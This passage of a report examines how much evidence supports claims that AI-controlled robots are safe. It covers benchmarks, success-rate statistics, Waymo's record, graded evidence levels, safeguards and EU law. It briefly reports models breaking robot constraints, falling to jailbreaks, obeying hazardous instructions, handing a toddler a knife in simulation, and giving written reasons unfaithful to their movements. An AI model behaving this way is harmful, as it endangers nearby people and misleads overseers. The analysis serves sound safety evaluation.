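Google DeepMind tests the semantic layer with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| ASIMOV-Injury | Whether a model recognises physical risks and how severe an injury could be |
| ASIMOV-Constraints | Whether it keeps to the limits of a particular robot, such as force and reach |
| ASIMOV-Video | Whether it notices danger developing in a video |
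| ASIMOV-Agentic | Whether it refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | Whether it resists harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones |

The first three make up ASIMOV-2.0. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, summarises ASIMOV-2.0's main finding as follows. Every leading model tested broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider a robot's limits, the physics and the images together. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025, and Hansen and Xu report large gains for ER 2 in following safety instructions. The earlier figure is still a reason not to rely only on the model's own judgement for protection.

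Results on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, are much better. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网科技), reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks and ER 2 resisted 82%. Argon is a different model from Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that the company announced on the same day, so its score doesn't measure how that VLA responds. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the attacker would have an even chance of success after about 140 attempts.

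These benchmarks test a model's judgement, which is only part of what a robot needs to avoid hurting someone. A model may correctly answer "stop" too late to prevent an injury. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews the available benchmarks and finds that they measure predicted intervention times in videos and responses in simulation, but not the full delay on a real robot between the danger appearing and the movement ending. *ARC* adds that ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a complete system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* has a stake in finding these gaps because it proposes two further layers to fill them, but a test of one model cannot cover the brakes, the gripper or the layout of the room.

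Developers also choose which of their own results to publish. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that a study of robots run by language models called for independent safety certification, like that in aviation or medicine. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an outside test in which three AI models, none of them Google's, controlled real robot arms and received hazardous instructions. Robocurve recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials.

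### Ninety-six per cent at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the new VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The most prominent evidence for its reliability came from two working Mercedes-Benz plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. An Apptronik Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. An ER model tracked the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reports a success rate of 96%.

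凤凰网科技 reports that the company did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line. The company describes the sorting as autonomous, but the report gives no count of human interventions. If the robot had succeeded in 96 of 100 runs, for example, but workers had helped it in 10 of those 96, it would have succeeded alone in 86%.

It is also unclear whether the 96% success rate refers to single brackets or full containers, which would make a large difference to a production manager's plans. If each container takes ten brackets and mistakes are independent, a 96% rate per bracket means that the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake ($0.96^{10}\approx0.66$), while a 96% rate per container means that it handled about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

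Other tasks gave lower rates. In tests outside the factory, Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier baseline model managed 0%, 29% and 0%. The range was even wider for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July. On an Apollo with five-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in 36%, as humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports from the company's charts. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a high rate on one task carries over even to its reverse.

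Google DeepMind reports a high success rate for one task, but its terms are more cautious. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users to exercise discretion before using its robotics models in production, commercial or public settings. It forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transportation and any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that could exclude much factory work, since a humanoid that drops metal parts may damage a car. Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik may be working under separate terms and with their own safeguards, but other customers may have only the public documents to go on.

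### How much a success rate proves

A success rate measured in a test is an estimate of the true rate, meaning the rate the robot would reach over very many runs in the same conditions. With $\hat p$ for the measured rate, $n$ for the number of runs and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval gives the true rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

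A measured rate of 96% could come from any of these tests:

| Successes | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 80.5% to 99.3% |
| 48 of 50 | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| 96 of 100 | 90.2% to 98.4% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 94.6% to 97.0% |

With 100 trials, the true failure rate could be from under 2% to almost 10%. If the robot handles one bracket a minute, it would fail between about 8 and 47 times in an eight-hour shift. Without knowing the number of trials, nobody outside the companies can tell which row applies to Mercedes-Benz.

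The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but robot failures can cluster, as they did across starting layouts in Grant and colleagues' tests. If engineers run trials in batches of $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes within a batch, the evidence is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 100 trials are worth about 53. Spreading the same 100 trials over more days, bins and lighting conditions would give better evidence at little extra cost.

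Serious failures require far more runs because they should be rare. Suppose a developer wants to show that a robot seriously injures someone or wrecks equipment in fewer than one run in 10,000. If the true rate $p$ were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no such failure in $n$ runs would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

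Developers would need about 30,000 runs without a serious failure, or about 47,000 in total if one occurs. At a minute per run, 30,000 runs would take one robot 500 hours or ten robots 50 hours each, which a factory could manage.

But one in 10,000 is a lenient standard for a robot that handles 480 brackets a shift, because it would permit a serious failure about every 21 shifts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million runs, or nearly six years of uninterrupted work by one robot. By then the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model, and runs by an old version are uncertain evidence about a new one. Safeguards and explanations could reduce the testing needed. If engineers can show that a force limit makes a whole class of injuries impossible, they don't need millions of runs to show that such injuries are rare.

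Success rates can also miss the most important failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at Xspark AI and several universities, points out that a task-completion rate counts tasks the robot completed unsafely along with those it completed safely. For example, an arm that brushes against a worker and then places a bracket correctly would count as a success. The survey recommends recording near misses, abnormal contacts, repeated attempts and human corrections as well as accidents.

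### The record of driverless cars

Waymo's cars have a far longer record than any robot arm or humanoid controlled by a VLA. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over that distance. A passenger can reasonably find this reassuring without knowing why the car braked at a particular junction.

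Waymo's comparison is more informative than Google DeepMind's 96% because it covers a stated amount of driving, counts a specific kind of harm and includes a human baseline. The 96% figure, as reported, does not include a rate for the workers who usually sort the brackets. However, Waymo did its own analysis, and the result depends on which drivers count as "comparable".

Even 270 million miles without a fatal crash can be too few to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 2.7 over this distance. An equally dangerous fleet would still have none about 7% of the time ($e^{-2.7}\approx0.07$), slightly above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

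On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, in which case a comparison of injury crashes would not include them.

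The cars could therefore have an excellent crash record and still mishandle a situation that any licensed driver should understand. The regulator did not need an explanation to suspend the service, but to know when the cars can safely return, someone has to find out whether they failed to detect the closure, detected it but misclassified it, or identified it correctly and drove on anyway. Each cause needs a different repair, and millions more miles on city streets would not show which one was responsible. A long record supports trust in conditions similar to those where the record was built, and explanations are more valuable where conditions are new or the record is short.

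Field records that show no harm also need careful reading. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. All four are plausible in a pilot where trained staff stand ready to intervene.

### Grading the evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels for judging how much such evidence shows. A level applies to a specific combination of robot, task, place and form of supervision, so the same humanoid could be at one level when sorting brackets and another when carrying tools. Each level keeps the requirements of the one before it and adds more.

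| Level | What the developer must be able to show |
|---|---|
| T0, none | Nothing yet: demonstrations may look good, but failures and human help may have gone unreported |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, predefined behaviour within independent limits on position, speed, force, energy and workspace, with an emergency stop and continuous human supervision |
| T2, partial | Selected skills with run-time monitoring and a controlled stop after a recognised fault, while a person remains ready to take over |
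| T3, conditional | A complete task within tested conditions, with the robot detecting in time when those conditions no longer hold |
| T4, high | Several tasks, with the robot handling foreseeable failures without immediate human help, and local protection that keeps working if the model or network fails |
| T5, sustained | Evidence that stays valid as models, sites and tasks change, through monitoring, traceable updates and repeated review |

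The survey assesses five things at every level: capability, safety, the dependability of the whole machine, the quality of the evidence, and how people govern the robot in use. The weakest of those that matter for safety limits the level. Raising the success rate at Mercedes-Benz from 96% to 99% would not raise the level if the emergency stop remained untested.

The published information does not support placing the Mercedes-Benz pilot above T0, because it omits the number of trials, the failures and the extent of human help. The companies may hold enough unpublished data to justify a higher level. The survey offers the levels as an analytical tool, not a certificate, and leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field, so two assessors could agree on all the facts and still choose different levels.

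None of the definitions requires an explanation of individual decisions. T1 requires no insight into the model, because its limits hold whatever the model does. From T3 upwards, the robot has to detect when it can no longer justify continuing and act before continuing becomes unsafe. The failure detectors are meant to do this, but their results on real robot arms have been mixed, so T3 may be harder to reach than its position in the middle of the scale suggests.

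Updates can also invalidate earlier evidence, whether the developer fine-tunes the model, recalibrates a camera or fits a new gripper. According to the survey, small changes may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may require a new evaluation. A developer that releases a new VLA every few months, as Google DeepMind did between July and November 2026, has to decide each time how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Nobody can yet determine this by comparing the internal workings of two versions, so repeating the tests is safer.

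### Safeguards that work without understanding the model

Engineers can limit a robot's speed, force and workspace with a separate controller that receives the model's commands and blocks or reduces any that exceed the limits. The controller works without any explanation of why the model issued a command. If the model misreads a shadow, follows a malicious instruction or has an undiscovered fault, the arm still cannot move faster than the limit, as long as the controller and its sensors work. Engineers can test a speed limiter much more thoroughly than a neural network with billions of parameters, because the limiter has few inputs and a simple rule.

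Stopping for people works in a similar way. To stop before contact, the robot must begin to react while the person is still at least this far away:

$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+B.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop and $B$ is the distance it travels while stopping. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm moves at 1 metre a second and stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres. The gap between them must be about 0.9 metres if the system uses a dedicated sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, and 3.2 metres if it uses a vision-language model that reacts in one second.

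Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average in a test of finding key moments in videos. An error of that size would matter a great deal beside a moving arm, although the test did not involve detecting people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast hazards to automatic local protection, because people react too slowly to many contacts, collisions and losses of balance. It reserves human judgement for ambiguous or high-stakes decisions that leave enough time to think.

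Simple safeguards have limits even for physical hazards. A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop at once, but a humanoid that freezes while balancing may fall on someone, and one carrying a heavy part may drop it. The safest response could be to put the load down, back away slowly or hand control to a person. Choosing among these takes some knowledge of what the robot is doing, which makes the safeguard more complicated and harder to test.

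The main objection is that a movement can be physically safe and still serve the wrong purpose. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife. A robot could have done this slowly, gently and within its permitted workspace, without exceeding any limit on speed or force. More generally, the survey says that a dependable controller can't determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised.

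Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting each robot to the tools, objects and places its job requires, and by requiring a person's approval for hazardous tools. For example, a robot arm in a fenced cell that contains only brackets cannot bring anyone a knife. These limits suit a factory much better than a home, where a useful robot may have to unload knives from a dishwasher while a child plays nearby.

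For homes, the safeguard would need a rule such as "never hand a knife to a child", and software can only apply that rule if it recognises both the knife and the child. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer of this kind, which developers can add to nearly any robot that a general-purpose model controls. Its planner and three checkpoints share one safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but a hazard that the policy omits could pass all three checkpoints. The checks also depend on reading the scene correctly, and misreading it is one way the model they supervise goes wrong.

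## What must be explained under laws and technical standards?

A manufacturer can limit a robot's speed and force without explaining its decisions. To sell the robot in the European Union, the manufacturer must also inform users, supervisors and authorities. These duties come mainly from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for machines. Few of them concern why a robot made a particular movement.

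### When the AI Act applies to a robot

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act cover high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret and properly use its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks, and any features that help to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, override it, and halt it in a safe state.

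If a robot arm sometimes closes its gripper before reaching a bowl, the provider could meet much of what both articles require by reporting an accurate success rate, listing the conditions in which the arm tends to fail, and providing a working stop button. Neither article requires the provider to identify the internal state that caused the gripper to close.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a robot's model is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment before sale. The model is still high-risk if the manufacturer is allowed to follow official standards instead of using an outside assessor, and does so.

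A model is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission's example of a model meant to prevent harm is a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot. An example of a model whose failure would be dangerous is a lane assistant that a carmaker sells for convenience but that could steer the car into a collision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act two months after the draft guidelines appeared, keeps both criteria. A VLA that carries heavy boxes past workers could therefore be a safety component even if its developer only meant it to move boxes.

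The condition about third-party assessment may still exclude that VLA. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for certain machines, including those with safety functions that rely on machine learning. If a simple, separate controller stops the robot to protect people, the manufacturer can argue that the VLA performs no safety function and is not high-risk. That argument is much harder to make if the VLA itself has to detect people and stop for them.

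### Where the postponement stands

Even a high-risk robot no longer has to meet Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act directly. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's amendment moved machinery into the group of products that mainly follow the law of their own sector, so only a few other articles of the Act still apply to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 13 and 14 and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

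The law firm Cooley sets out how the dates changed. The high-risk duties for AI in products such as machinery were due on 2 August 2027 and moved back a year. The main dates for a robot manufacturer are now these:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment decisions |
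| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in other products, such as toys, and the latest date for the equivalent machinery requirements |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In December 2026, robot manufacturers therefore still work under the older Machinery Directive, and neither Articles 13 and 14 nor their replacements bind them yet.

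Under the AI Act, a manufacturer can keep selling a type of high-risk system that was on the market before the duties begin, unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design. Whether robots get similar treatment will depend on the new machinery requirements. Developers update VLAs often, so someone will have to decide which updates count as significant changes.

### Does the right to an explanation cover a movement?

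Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them. The right applies only when the deployer made the decision using a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. That person can then ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not extend to a robot's physical actions. Closing a gripper is not a decision by the deployer about a person, and Article 86 is not among the articles that still apply to AI in machinery. The right could cover a decision that someone makes using a robot's data. If a warehouse used a humanoid's recordings to rate its workers and dismissed one as a result, the worker could probably ask for an explanation of the dismissal, but the warehouse would not have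 to explain why the robot moved as it did.

### The duty to communicate "why"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer to requiring explanations of movements. Under its ergonomic principles, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why". CEMA, an association of agricultural machinery manufacturers, points out that the regulation has no transition period.

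The duty applies to planned actions, so it concerns what operators learn before the machine moves, not a diagnosis afterwards. "Operators" include people who install, adjust, clean or repair the machine. Someone who is only standing in the danger zone is an "exposed person", and this passage does not give exposed persons a right to an explanation.

Robots that write a subtask before moving could meet much of this duty. A screen could show "picking up the bowl" as the action and "to clear the table" as the reason. But the passage requires only that the explanation be comprehensible, and sets no test of whether it is faithful. A policy like TacitVLA, whose written reasons do not affect the current movement, could therefore comply.

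The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is also unclear which robots the passage covers. A manufacturer could argue that a VLA no longer evolves once its weights are fixed. An authority could reply that the VLA's behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, the passage would cover nearly every robot that runs on a foundation model.

### Records that only an authority can request

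The European Union's machinery rules require a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software on the machine. The log must cover the five years after each software upload. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decision-making, and that data must remain available for a year.

Both records serve only to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. This regulation gives workers, employers and insurers no right to the records, although a court might order disclosure under other laws.

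The duty to record decisions may also not cover the model that chose the movement. Suppose a separate controller stops a humanoid when someone comes close, while a VLA decides how to carry a box. The controller is the safety system, so its record should show when it detected a person and when it sent the stop command. To explain a dropped box, an investigator would also need a record of the VLA's command to open the hand, but the regulation does not clearly require one.

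### What a remote supervisor must see and do

Special rules cover autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The function must also alert the supervisor to present or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

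This function lets the supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must also perform its own safety functions when it receives a remote order, so a supervisor's mistake should not override its protection against collisions.

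These limits exclude much of the remote help that developers are testing. The permitted actions do not include telling a robot to pick up the other bowl or taking over its arm to finish a grasp. A company could offer such help through a separate remote-control mode, but that mode would have to meet its own requirements, such as stopping automatically when the person loses control.

The supervisor has a right to a view and an alert, but not to a reason for the robot's behaviour. Manufacturers already know how to provide the view with cameras and sensors. An alert about an impending danger is harder because it requires a prediction. The failure detector MIND usually raised its alarm only after $\pi_{0.5}$ had begun to fail. The regulation sets no minimum warning time and no limit on false alarms, so a poor detector might satisfy the wording. It also sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor,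 although its ergonomic principles include avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

Laws like these state what a machine must achieve, and manufacturers often rely on technical standards for the details. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard ISO 10218, covers safe design, risk reduction and user information for industrial robots. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because an arm becomes a working system only once someone adds a gripper, a task and a workplace. The second part covers how to integrate the robot into such a system, including the limits on contact force when people and robots share a space.

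"Information for use" mainly means instructions and warnings that the manufacturer prepares in advance. The standard protects people through measures such as stop functions, safe distances and limits on speed and force. It does not apply to household robots or to service robots in places open to the public.

A humanoid doesn't fit this approach well, because it may fall over when it loses power. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO is therefore developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes the standard's scope as industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. The scope excludes robots in homes and other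 non-industrial settings, and inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid.

The new standard's published scope deals with hazards and does not mention explaining decisions. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their workplaces.

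IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers only transparency. Other standards cover force limits and stopping distances. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a manual with example scenarios gets a low grade. A robot gets a middle grade if it can briefly explain its latest action on request, and a higher one if it can also describe what it would do in a hypothetical situation. IEEE 7001 does not set a single minimum grade for all robots.

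This suits robots driven by foundation models, because the same robot can be transparent to one group and opaque to another. A humanoid might answer an operator's questions fluently but keep no record that an accident investigator could use. However, a high grade for users would not show that the robot's answers were faithful to how it made its decisions.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, an official but voluntary US framework, treats explainability and interpretability as characteristics of trustworthy AI. An American manufacturer can ignore it without breaking the law. The EU's duty to communicate "what" and "why" is narrower but binding.

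### A dropped load

Suppose that in spring 2027 a humanoid in a European factory is carrying a ten-kilogram box of metal parts at a height of one metre. The box falls beside a worker, and nobody is hurt. The fall takes

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 1}{9.81}}\approx 0.45\ \text{seconds}.$$

With a communication delay of 150 milliseconds, a remote supervisor would first see the box slip with 0.3 seconds left, which is too late to intervene, and stopping the robot would not stop the box.

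Under the European Union's machinery rules, a piece that a machine is holding must not fall, even if the power fails, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. The manufacturer of a humanoid that carries boxes could meet these requirements with a hand that stays closed without power and a stop procedure in which the robot puts the box down before it switches off.

Once the box has fallen, different people have different claims to information:

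| Person | What the regulation provides | Could a robot with a current VLA supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker nearby who is not an operator | Protection from falling objects, but no reasons for the drop | No explanation required |
| Operator | Planned actions and the reasons for them, plus instructions and warnings about remaining risks | It can describe the plan, but its reasons may not be faithful |
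| Remote supervisor | A view of the robot and its working area, and an alert | Yes for the view and for an alert after the drop; an earlier alert is unreliable |
| National authority | On request, a year of data from the safety systems and a log of software versions | Yes, through ordinary logging software |

The operator's entry is less useful than it looks. If the robot planned to carry the box to a shelf, it had no planned drop to communicate.

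When a robot drops a box, a safety engineer would want to know whether the box slipped, the VLA opened the hand, or a stop command cut the power to the fingers. Records of grip force, motor commands and stop signals could distinguish these causes without anyone understanding the network, much as failure-reconstruction systems use sensor records. But if the VLA opened the hand, those records can't show why. Its reasoning chain might contain "the box is on the shelf", but the hand may have opened for a different reason.

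The engineer could investigate further if the company had saved the camera images, the instruction, the model version and the starting noise. With these, someone with access to the network could run it again and test whether changing its estimate of the box's position kept the hand closed.

From August 2028, the manufacturer may also have to report serious incidents if the robot's AI is high-risk. Under the AI Act, these include deaths and serious harm to health or property. A box that lands next to someone would probably not count, although the same fault could injure someone later.

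### Can manufacturers meet these duties?

Arguably, these robots' decisions can't be explained to their supervisors. If an explanation must describe the process that actually produced a movement, no current VLA can reliably provide one. MIND's notes were usually wrong about the type of failure, and a written reasoning chain may not be faithful to the process behind the movement. An authority that demanded a faithful reason for every movement would in effect ban these robots from European factories.

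However, the law demands much less. The duty to communicate reasons covers planned actions, and only where relevant. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art makes some of its objectives unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible. Most of the other duties concern records, views of the working area, alerts and stop functions, which engineers can provide without understanding the network.

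The reply is right about the wording, and it makes a ban unlikely. But under that wording, a manufacturer could comply fully and still be unable to tell the safety engineer why the hand opened. The Commission could narrow this gap when it writes the requirements for 2028, for example by making manufacturers record the VLA's inputs and commands as well as the safety controller's, which is feasible with current technology. The state-of-the-art clause could also require more over time, because a manufacturer that ignores a proven method of explaining movements will find it harder to argue that it came as close as possible.
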